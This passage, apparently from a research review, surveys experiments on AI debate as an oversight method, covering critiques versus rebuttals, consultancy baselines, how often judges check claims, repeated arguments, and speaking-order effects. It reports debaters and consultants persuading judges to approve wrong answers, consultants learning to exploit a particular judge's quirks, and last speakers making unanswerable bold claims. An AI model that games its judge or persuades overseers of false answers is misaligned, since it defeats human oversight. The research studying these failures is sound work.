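| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 93.6% |
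| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 86.6% |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts.

The whole gain came from the critique. In the first three pairings, adding it to the bare answer raised macro-F1 by between 14 and 18.5 points. Adding the four later speeches changed the score by about one point, up or down. Irving and colleagues proposed checking whether the judge's opinion settles during a debate. Here, it had nearly always settled by the end of the critic's first speech.

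That speech was itself a reply, so only the further exchange proved useless. The experiment can't measure how much the critic gained from seeing the answer, because the judge would also need to read a second model's work on the same problem, written without seeing the first model's answer. Elasky and colleagues tried a debate between two proposers but abandoned it early because the judge scored each debater only on its own answer, which gave the debaters no reason to engage with each other.

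### What the rebuttals changed

Similar scores can hide changes in individual verdicts that cancel out. The rebuttals changed one of 120 verdicts with Gemini and 36 of 976 with the larger Qwen pairing. The error rates imply that, of those 36 changes, about 14 corrected a mistake and 22 introduced one.

The rebuttals changed the verdicts of the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, much more often. Of its 988 verdicts, 132 changed, 104 of them from rejecting the answer to approving it. The rebuttals mainly made this judge more lenient. Wrong approvals rose from 11.1% of all verdicts to 14.9%, while wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. Roughly half the changes were improvements, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

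The debaters also often had little to rebut, because the critic was allowed to agree with the proposer and did so on two-thirds to four-fifths of the answers, depending on the pairing. Rebuttals are unlikely to change the judge's mind when the debaters agree, so these debates raise the share of unchanged verdicts. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic disputed about 221 answers. If all 36 changed verdicts came from those debates, the rebuttals changed about one in six of the disputed verdicts. Agreement is a weaker explanation for the Gemini result, because the critic disputed 36 answers and the rebuttals changed at most one of those verdicts.

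### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues argue that for debate to work, the critic must be better at recognising wrong answers than the judge is when it reads only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says.

The first condition explains why a strong debater isn't enough. In every pairing, the debater checked answers better than it produced them, assessing 76% to 91% correctly. But a critic helps only if it also checks answers better than the judge does. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better.

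To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review each correct verdict and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program on an input or working out the puzzle's rule.

| Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
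| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges in the last two pairings checked much less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise and accept what the debaters had said. They checked more often after a full debate than after the critique alone, so the rebuttals may have made them more careful, but any extra care did little to improve their verdicts. These programming figures come from samples of 51 to 89 verdicts, with margins of error of 10 to 13 points, and nobody had yet compared the AI reviewer's labels with a person's.

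In one gpt-oss debate, a good rebuttal did not help the judge. The proposer had written a program that printed 4 when the input was 0, although the correct output was 1. In its final speech, the critic pointed out that the program failed on this input, though it misstated the output as 0. The judge then made a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program contained no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

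A debate from the larger Qwen pairing went better. The problem asked for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program accepted any s of at least n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the answer, it repeated the examples from the problem and approved the program. After the full debate, in which the critic had stated the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

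Elasky and colleagues credit the critic's opening for this. But in the published transcript of that opening, the critic presents a test with two nodes and a total of 2, which is also impossible, and accepts the program's answer of "Yes", so the decisive objection may have come in a later speech. Rebuttals can matter in a particular debate even if they make no difference on average.

Other transcripts suggest why they usually don't. In one, the critic skipped a step when tracing a correct program and so rejected it. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. In a puzzle debate, a critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and stuck to its objection even after the proposer quoted the row again.

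It is also unclear how much even the better judges checked. Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect the judge was largely accepting the critic's view without checking it. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would have done worse anyway. Still, the high rates of checking in the table cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can work through an example and then follow the critic regardless. If judges mostly follow the critic, rebuttals have little chance to help, because the rules don't let the critic change its position.

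### Prompts, computation and cost

The size of debate's advantage depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The researchers originally told the judge to work through an example itself, treat the proposer's defence as biased, and reject an answer only if it could name an input on which the program failed. They examined correct programs that the judge had approved after the critique but rejected after the full debate, and found that it had often invented a failure. In one case, both debaters had correctly described how a program worked, and the judge overruled them because of a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevented.

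They therefore repeated the judging with a simpler prompt and with a larger judge, using the same debates each time.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

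Full debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 2 because consultancy improved while both kinds of debate stayed almost the same. The lead was no longer statistically significant. The result for rebuttals is much steadier, since full debate didn't score higher than opening-only debate in any row. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in all four formats, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in a form the software couldn't read.

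Consultancy can be a misleading baseline for another reason. In all three competition maths pairings that the companion post adds, judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the answer alone.

| Debaters / judge, maths | Answer only | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
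| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first row, full debate beats consultancy by 15.5 points but beats the bare answer by only 4.9. Long one-sided defences seem to persuade the judge to approve wrong answers, and a critic prevents some of this. The later speeches did not help in either Qwen pairing and may have made the smaller judge worse, since it scored 5 points lower with them.

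Only the gpt-oss pairing shows a possible benefit from rebuttals. In both programming and maths, the critique lowered the judge's score by about two points, and the rebuttals raised it by about the same amount, returning it to roughly where it was before the judge read either debater's arguments. In programming, the rebuttals changed about 37 verdicts from wrong to correct and 26 from correct to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

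Elasky and colleagues used double consultancy to test whether extra computation explained debate's lead on the programming problems. In the larger Qwen pairing, adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, but the improvement was not significant. In the smaller pairing, it lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). More one-sided argument therefore did not provide the benefit of a critic. The researchers did not repeat this test on the puzzles.

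Rebuttals are expensive given how few verdicts they change. In most pairings, a full debate used about twice as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as an opening-only debate. On the puzzles, a full debate cost $1.55 with the Opus models and $0.49 with the Gemini models, compared with $0.76 and $0.13 for an opening-only debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend the shorter format when the only aim is to label an answer right or wrong.

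### Where rebuttals might still help

The experiment was large enough to rule out a big benefit from rebuttals in programming but not in the puzzles. Based on the number of changed verdicts, the plausible effect of rebuttals on accuracy in the larger Qwen pairing ranges from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of about half a point. For the Opus pairing, which had only 119 puzzles, the range is from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of about 5.

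Programs and grid puzzles may also be poor tests of rebuttals. The proposer's whole answer fits into its first speech, so a critic can examine all of it at once. Later speeches can't reveal hidden evidence either, because the judge can see the full problem. The theoretical case for long debates concerns arguments too large to write out, and none of these problems needed one. Khan and colleagues hid the evidence from the judge, but each debater could choose its best quotations for the opening.

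A commenter on the companion post objected that the format was closer to a grading aid than to adversarial debate. The prompts called it a collaborative review, and the critic could win by agreeing with a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues agreed and said they also wanted to test zero-sum debates. The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate over consultancy. Elasky and colleagues replied with figures for plain accuracy, which debate had raised by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings.

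The most important limit is that nobody had trained these models to debate. They had only instructions and some basic coaching. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues called their result a mildly negative sign for debate, but added that it might change if models learned to use later rounds to challenge the opponent's earlier claims. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about the value of rebuttals in training. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, adding a rebuttal did help when the judge was deliberately weak.

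## Whether seeing the opponent's case improves the arguments

In most experiments with AI judges, rebuttals hardly changed the verdict. Either the debaters wrote poor replies, or the judges made poor use of good ones. We can't tell which from judge accuracy alone, so some researchers have examined the arguments to see whether debaters who have read the opponent's case answer it, find better evidence or mostly repeat themselves.

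### The same speeches without sight of the opponent

Arnesen and colleagues ran the closest test in 2024, comparing debate with double consultancy on questions about short stories that the judge couldn't see. Debaters read the opponent's opening before writing their second speech, while consultants saw only their own opening.

The consultants still knew the opposing answer and had been instructed to criticise it. The comparison therefore measures what a debater gains from reading the opponent's arguments, beyond what it could guess from the answer alone.

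The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained to predict the verdicts human judges had given in two earlier experiments. Before this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters, then practised against themselves. In each practice debate, one side wrote two alternative openings and two alternative second speeches to follow each of them, which produced four complete debates. A second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that side, and an opening's score was the average over the two debates that contained it. Training made the better speech in each pair more likely, and more strongly so when the scores were further apart. For speeches with scores r₁ and r₂,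 the target preference for the first was

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 80%, while scores of 0.8 and 0.79 give only 52%. Two of the three pairs from each practice debate compared second speeches, so training directly rewarded any rebuttal that persuaded the judge.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only learned by imitation. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points over the same training (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the reward never depended on which answer was right. The consultants were trained the same way, except that the judge read only one side. By the end of training, they persuaded the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but judge accuracy showed no clear trend.

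The table gives judge accuracy averaged over the stages of training. "Easier" questions are the 66% on which the imitation-trained debater defended the right answer when it could choose a side.

| Format | What the judge reads | Easier | Harder | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 73.5% | 56.7% | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 79.2% | 59.3% | 72% |
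| Double consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% | 75% |
| Debate | The same, but the second speeches can reply | 82.5% | 65.7% | 77% |

### What is left for refutation

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, and double consultancy beat single consultancy by 7. Of those 7 points, 4 came from hearing a case for each answer and 3 from reading the two cases side by side. That leaves 2 points for everything else, or about 1.5 using the less rounded figures for easier and harder questions. Nearly all of this remaining gap comes from the harder questions, where debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones.

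Refutation could explain this lead, but so could training, since the consultants had never practised against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues separated the two by training new models to give only one speech. Neither side can then reply, and a debate looks exactly like a double consultancy to the judge. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with both. From the halfway point, judges were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

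Training against an opponent therefore seems to have improved the arguments even when the debater never saw the opponent's speech. A debater has a reason to support its claims if its speech will appear next to an opponent's, because the judge can compare the evidence. This incentive alone could explain the whole 2-point lead, even if refutation added nothing.

The judge was also as accurate with one-speech debates as with two-speech debates. This comparison is more informative than cutting the later rounds from longer debates, because the one-speech debaters had trained for a single speech and had no reason to save anything for a second. But the judge's training may have led it to give too little weight to later speeches. For consultancies from Khan and colleagues' experiment, the researchers trained it on only the first speech, paired with the verdict a person had given after the third.

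The results come from one small debating model and one kind of question. The two possible answers were short and known in advance, which made the opponent's case fairly easy to anticipate. Seeing the opponent's case might matter more when the opponent can make an argument that nobody would have guessed.

### What the debaters wrote

The changes in the speeches fit the explanation based on training. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-trained version. The consultant quoted 70% less, although this change was barely significant. 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The consultants had been told to include new material, so an instruction alone didn't prevent repetition.

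The debaters' skill also carried over better to another judge. When Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models, the correlation between success with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit one judge's quirks.

These measures show that the debaters used more evidence but not that they answered each other well. In one debate between fully trained copies, the debaters argue about why a family is travelling together. Debater A says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes Reba, who expects to have "a good-sized community built up" because they can have as many babies as they want. Debater B says they are travelling to make money, and quotes Grampa boasting about the hundred million dollars he made.

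Both debaters begin their second speeches by accusing the opponent, in almost identical words, of misinterpreting a quotation. Debater A objects that Grampa's remark is a personal grievance and doesn't show what the family wants. This is a fair reply, though a careful judge might have noticed the problem without it. Debater B objects that Reba is talking about having children, not founding a community, but the quotation mentions a community. Debater B also adds a new quotation in which Grampa complains about the vehicle, which has little to do with why they are travelling.

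Debater A's answer calls the family missionaries, and Debater B's best objection is that the story mentions no religious motive. But Debater B had that answer from the start and could have made the objection in its opening statement.

Training can also worsen the tone of replies. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, Alice's rebuttals began to include text in capitals and accusations against Bob.

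### How often later speeches repeat earlier ones

Much stronger models also return to old arguments. In Lai (2026), *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from university tournaments in six languages, with two models on each side. Each debate had eight short speeches: two openings, two rebuttals, two in the style of cross-examination and two closings. Every speaker could read all the earlier speeches.

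Lai had another model divide the speeches into separate arguments, then found the most similar earlier argument for each one using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. People compared and labeled a sample of 200 of these pairs in English and Chinese. Based on their labels, weighted to represent all the arguments, about 21% of English arguments and 17% of Chinese ones substantively repeated an earlier argument, and another 35% and 38% partly repeated or extended one.

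In a debate about art, for example, GPT-5.5 argued that the quality of art can be "assessed objectively". Two speeches later, its teammate DeepSeek-V3.2 argued that it can be "evaluated objectively".

Similarity isn't always a fault, because a rebuttal has to refer back to the claim it answers. Lai sampled 200 pairs from the most similar 10% and had a model classify the purpose of the later argument in each pair.

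| Function of the later argument | English | Chinese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant restatement | 40% | 17% | 28.5% |
| Rebuttal or response | 28% | 42% | 35% |
| Refinement or extension | 32% | 41% | 36.5% |

An automatic similarity score would therefore penalise many useful replies. It also correlated only weakly with the human labels (rank correlation 0.195), so it is better suited to comparing large groups of debates than to judging a single speech.

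Telling each speaker to add at least one new argument, example or other consideration reduced similarity in all six languages. A separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the English and Chinese debates out of 10. In English, the instruction raised the scores for engaging with the other side by 0.70 and for the final arguments by 0.76. The gains in Chinese were 0.10 and 0.27, and neither was significant. The instruction also made the debates longer, by 24% in English and 30% in Chinese. Extra length doesn't seem to explain the English gains, since the Chinese debates grew more but improved less.

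Gemini also scored the arguments on 20 of the motions after four, six and eight speeches. They already averaged about 8.2 after the first four speeches, which were the openings and first rebuttals, and the last four made no detectable difference. The scores were close to the top of the scale, which could hide a small improvement. Lai didn't score the openings alone, so we can't tell what the first rebuttals added. The motions had no known correct answers, so even a clear rise in quality wouldn't have shown that the debates brought anyone closer to the truth.

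### Scoring a reply

A reply can fail by repeating earlier arguments, ignoring an important point, or answering an argument that the opponent didn't make. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells judges to treat unanswered arguments as conceded and to penalise speeches that add new arguments without engaging with the opponent's. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), which is about authors' replies to peer reviewers, similarly rewards replies that cover every major criticism.

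These scoring rules describe what researchers want from a reply but don't measure how often models provide it. For *ArgBench* (2026), three people rated counterarguments by several models on a five-point scale. Qwen3-32B, after training on the task, averaged about 3.2 for countering the original argument but only 2.6 for relevance. In a competition where models debated using a supplied collection of arguments, *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025) found that the models debated well but tended to be wordy.

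New evidence doesn't necessarily make a rebuttal stronger either. *Defend* (2026) tested a tool that helps authors answer peer reviewers. Retrieving relevant papers made the replies more factually correct but didn't make them better at refuting the criticism, according to an AI judge. In a hidden-passage debate, by contrast, a new quotation may directly disprove what the opponent has said.

Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, tested whether models engage more closely when someone asks them to. Four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B answered questions separately, then revised their answers over four more rounds. The questions came from AIME (competition maths), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The researchers compared three kinds of discussion:

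- In ordinary discussion, each model read the others' answers and updated its own.
- In a second version, the instructions also told each model to evaluate the others' answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions.
- In the third, called TrueMAD, each model wrote separate advice to every other model about that model's answer. The recipients then revised their answers and were free to reject the advice.

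Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the revised answers from 1 to 10 on three qualities. Rebuttal precision measures whether the reply identifies the exact error in a specific argument and explains why it matters. Evidence independence measures whether the model reasons for itself rather than just following the majority. Novel contribution measures whether the reply adds something relevant, such as a counterexample or a missing condition. The table averages the results over the three sets of questions.

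| Discussion | Rebuttal precision | Evidence independence | Novel contribution | Accuracy of individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 53.9% |
| With an instruction to engage | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 54.5% |
| With advice to each model (TrueMAD) | 4.7 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 57.6% |

Simply asking for engagement produced almost two-thirds of TrueMAD's gain in rebuttal precision and all of its gain in novelty, but only about a sixth of its gain in accuracy. Replies can therefore score much higher on these measures without leading to many more correct answers. Even with TrueMAD, rebuttal precision stayed below the middle of the scale.

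TrueMAD needs 12 extra pieces of writing before each revision, so Bao and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation explained its benefit. In one control, the models wrote the same number of general notes about all the answers, which the researchers distributed at random. In another, each model criticised its own answer three times. TrueMAD beat the first control by 2.6 points and the second by 3.2. Having another model examine a particular answer therefore seems to help, though Bao and colleagues caution that each method started from a different set of initial answers.

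The advice also helped models keep correct answers. In ordinary discussion of the maths questions, a model with a wrong answer was 0.85 times as likely to correct it as a model with the right answer was to abandon it. With TrueMAD, it was 1.96 times as likely. A reply can therefore help by defending a sound argument as well as by attacking a faulty one.

### Discussion without a judge

The models in TrueMAD had no assigned sides and no separate judge to persuade. They revised their own answers, and the researchers took the majority's final answer as the group's. The setup gave no model a reason to defend an answer it had found to be wrong. Bao and colleagues' results therefore show that specific criticism can help capable models solve a problem, but they don't show that a weaker judge would benefit from rebuttals by two opponents competing to win.

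Similar limits apply to Ji (2026), *More Debate, Same Evidence*, in which three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decided whether a passage supported a claim. One played a sceptic, one an advocate and one a subject expert. They argued separately in the first round and could read each other's arguments before the second. A fixed rule, based mainly on majority vote, then combined their verdicts.

The second round added little new material. Ji measured how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything in the first round, and the median was only 0.068, where 0 means no difference. Arguments with more new material were somewhat less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.21). Ji suggests that models may bring in new material more often when the example is difficult.

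Seeing the earlier arguments may still have helped. On one set of claims from Wikipedia, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when it could see the previous round and 78.8% when it couldn't. If this gap is real, a reader can benefit from an argument even without having anything new to say about it. But in Ji's main experiment, accuracy on the same dataset ranged from 78.4% to 82.4% when only the order of the speakers changed, so ordinary variation could explain much of the gap. Hiding the previous round may also have hidden each model's own earlier argument.

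A reply can also be precise but wrong. DeepSeek was told to score the reasoning, not whether the answer agreed with anyone else's, so it might give a high score for precision to a debater who confidently identified a nonexistent error. A model in TrueMAD could work through the problem again before accepting such a criticism, but a weaker judge might not be able to. Some of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested mostly accepted the debaters' claims without checking them.

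## Speaking order and the last word

With sequential turns, the second speaker gets the last word. The table shows what each debater has read when Alice and Bob give two speeches each and Alice starts.

| Speech | Opposing speeches its author has read, simultaneous turns | Opposing speeches its author has read, sequential turns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | None | None |
| Bob's first | None | Alice's first |
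| Alice's second | Bob's first | Bob's first |
| Bob's second | Alice's first | Alice's first and second |
| **Speeches nobody answers** | Alice's second and Bob's second | Bob's second |

Simultaneous turns treat the debaters equally, but they leave both final speeches unanswered, whereas alternating turns leave only one. This matters because, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out, debaters can make much bolder claims when they know the opponent can't respond.

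The same paper analyses a simplified debate in which the answer is a number and the debaters reveal facts that push the judge's estimate up or down. Suppose the estimate ends at 0.7 if the debater pushing it up speaks last, and at 0.5 if the other debater does. Speaking order then changes the result by 0.2. Even in the best case, debaters playing optimally could give answers that are off by half that amount, or 0.1. The paper's rule of thumb is that if reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth.

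### Conflicting experiments

Kenton and colleagues compared the two turn styles in 2024 and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. They concluded that the asymmetry in speaking order was unimportant. But accuracy is a poor measure of this asymmetry, because they randomly assigned which debater defended the right answer. A judge could be right 90% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and 70% when the honest debater speaks first. This judge strongly favours the last speaker but is right 80% of the time on average, the same as a judge who is right 80% of the time in either order.

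Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, counted wins by speaking order. Four models debated in pairs on 145 subjective questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Each debater spoke three times, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. In the sequential version, each pair debated every question twice, with a different model opening each time, for a total of 290 debates per pair.

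If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates. The second speaker needs at least 163 wins, or 56%, for the advantage to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and won well over that in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so order could change fewer of the results.

However, the second speaker may also have had the better side. The opener chose which side to defend, and the other model had to take the opposite one. Before the opener chose, the researchers described to it a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The opener often picked the side that would please this judge. But the real judge had no such outlook, so the opener may often have defended the side that a neutral judge found weaker.

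Reversing which model opened doesn't correct for this, because both models could choose the same side when they opened. The judge also seems to have consistently preferred one side of a question, favouring the same side in an average of 86% of the 12 sequential debates on each question. Some of the second speaker's advantage could therefore come from the choice of sides. The experiment also can't show whether speaking order made verdicts less accurate, because the questions had no right answers.

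An older paper, *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), found that GPT-3.5 as a judge favoured the side that spoke last, even when the prompt always listed the two sides in the same order. It also tended to choose whichever side the prompt listed second.

### The detective stories

People showed the opposite preference, favoring the side that spoke first, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of 369 people read an AI-written debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The sides took turns giving an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

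In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias in human judgement. The accuracy gap was even larger among the 72 people who read an unaltered debate. They were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. The first speaker won about 61% of all verdicts, and 71% of those on unaltered debates.

These figures don't isolate the effect of order, because there were only four stories and the speaking order for each never changed. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The table shows accuracy by story among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, and the verdicts of six AI judges on the unmanipulated debates.

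| Story | True side spoke | People's accuracy | AI judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

Accuracy in the last two stories differs by 22 points, as much as the reported effect of speaking order, although both stories used the same order. If order made no difference, the two stories with the highest accuracy would still share the same order one time in three. Liu and colleagues write that they balanced speaking order, but they did so only across stories, not within any of them.

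Still, the difficulty of the mysteries doesn't obviously explain the result. On the website that hosts the stories, readers mostly agreed about the culprits in the quarterback and trophy stories and were more divided about the necklace and the briefcase, so each order had one easier and one harder mystery, at least for people who could read the whole story. The AI judges were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so they didn't find the debates harder when the true side spoke second. Twelve verdicts for each order are too few to show that AI judges favour the last speaker. They do make it more plausible that people favoured the first speaker, though how strongly is uncertain.

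### When the speakers also decide

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found a first-speaker advantage among models that discuss a question and then vote. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and could change their answers. The majority's final answer counted as the group's. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions.

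The stronger and weaker models gave different answers to some questions when working alone. When the group then chose one of those two answers, it chose the stronger model's 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Across all questions, the groups were right 68.8% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Speaking order had less effect on whose answer the group chose when the stronger model had a bigger lead in ability.

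When the stronger model spoke last, it followed two copies of another model, so it may have been giving in to an apparent majority and not just to whoever spoke first. When the researchers told it to be less agreeable, it regained about 10 points of influence, and the groups' accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

Like the earlier experiments without a judge, this one provides little evidence about debaters who have fixed sides and a separate judge to persuade. Many experiments that researchers call debates have the same limitation, because only 38% of the approaches covered in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) leave the final decision to a single judge.

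The effect of speaking order may also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. In the early rounds, all three agents' attitudes leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, the order made little difference. But in Xu and colleagues' groups, the first speaker's advantage lasted through all four rounds.

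### Where a speech appears and what its author has read

Bob could benefit from speaking last for two reasons. One is the order itself, since the judge reads his speech after Alice's, which might matter even if he had never seen hers. The other is rebuttal, because he knows what she has said and can aim his speech at her weakest point.

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| The same simultaneous speeches, with the order on the page reversed | Where each speech appears |
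| Simultaneous and sequential debates, with Alice's speech always printed first | What Bob has read |
| Sequential debates, with Alice and Bob exchanging places | Both |

The first comparison doesn't work for sequential debates because, as Carro and colleagues point out, reversing the speeches would put Bob's reply before the argument it answers. Their sequential experiment therefore used the third comparison, which can't separate the two causes. Xu and colleagues' experiment can't separate them either, because moving the stronger model changed what every later speaker had read.

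The best way to separate the effect of position from the effect of reading the opponent's speeches is to combine the first two comparisons and record how often Bob wins. Suppose he wins 54% of simultaneous debates when his speeches come second on the page, and 60% of sequential ones. If the debaters are otherwise evenly matched, about four points of his advantage come from position and six from having read Alice's speeches. A one-round debate is the cleanest test because researchers can keep Alice's speech the same and change only Bob's. In longer debates, Alice's later speeches also change because she is answering a different speech.

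Kenton and colleagues used a design that was almost right for testing the effect of speaking order. Alice's speeches came before Bob's in the transcript in every turn style, but their comparison of turn styles reports the judges' accuracy and not how often Bob won.

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) offers some evidence on the effect of position alone. It describes an experiment that changed the order of viewpoints that models had written independently. Xu and colleagues report that the later viewpoints had more influence on the outcome.

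The detective debates also come close to testing the effect of speaking position alone. The researchers planned each side's case in advance, and the prompts told the models to answer the opponent's planned claim, not its actual wording. The last speaker therefore had no real advantage from reading the other speeches. For the same reason, the researchers could easily have run every story in both orders, which would have separated the effect of order from the effect of the story.

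### Remedies and their costs

When debaters write each round simultaneously, neither has the advantage of having read more than the other. But both final speeches go unanswered, and in a one-round debate neither side can reply at all, although economic theory sometimes favours allowing a reply. Simultaneous writing also won't help if the judge prefers whatever comes last on the page.

In a live debate, someone also has to hold back whichever speech is finished first and release both together, so that the slower debater can't read the other's speech and the judge can't form an opinion before the second speech arrives. This adds some waiting, and the judge still has to read one speech before the other.

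Swapping positions controls for the order in which the answers appear on the page. Khan and colleagues recommended judging each debate twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of judgements needed. When Kenton and colleagues used both orders, accuracy didn't change significantly and the results became only slightly less variable. Their judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in other formats, but they concluded that randomising the order of the answers was enough.

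Some precaution like this is necessary, though. Kenton and colleagues learned from the earlier team that when the team judged debates in only one order, the correct answer always came first. A judge with a slight preference for the first answer would then have looked more accurate than it was.

With sequential turns, swapping positions means running a new debate, so the debaters' compute doubles too, but it makes comparisons between debaters fairer. When Carro and colleagues had each model open once, o3 ranked first and Claude Sonnet 4 second, as they did with simultaneous turns.

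Randomising the order takes no extra effort and prevents either side from benefiting on average, but individual verdicts can still depend on the order drawn. For the imaginary judge who is right 90% of the time in one order and 70% in the other, changing the order would reverse at least one verdict in five. This doesn't matter much when researchers only want an average, but it does when someone has to act on a particular verdict. Randomising also doesn't stop the last speaker from using that turn to make a bold claim.

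Competitive policy debate bars new arguments in the final four speeches, and judges enforce this by ignoring any new topic. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends this rule. The order of the teams also flips when the rebuttals begin, so the side defending the proposition speaks both first and last. The drawback is that this side's first rebuttal has to answer two opposing speeches in a row with no extra time.

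A weaker judge may struggle to apply this rule, because it must tell a new argument from a fuller version of an old one. The rule can also exclude the truth if it covers evidence as well as arguments, as it did in the detective debates. In the exchange about the alien ship, the most useful quotation first appeared in a counter-argument, that side's last speech, so a ban on new evidence would have kept it from the judge.

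## Rebuttals when debaters are optimised or trained to win

Removing the rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but their debaters were only given instructions, not trained. In training, the judge's verdict also determines which speeches the model learns to produce more often. A rebuttal round could therefore change what debaters learn to say even if it rarely changes a verdict.

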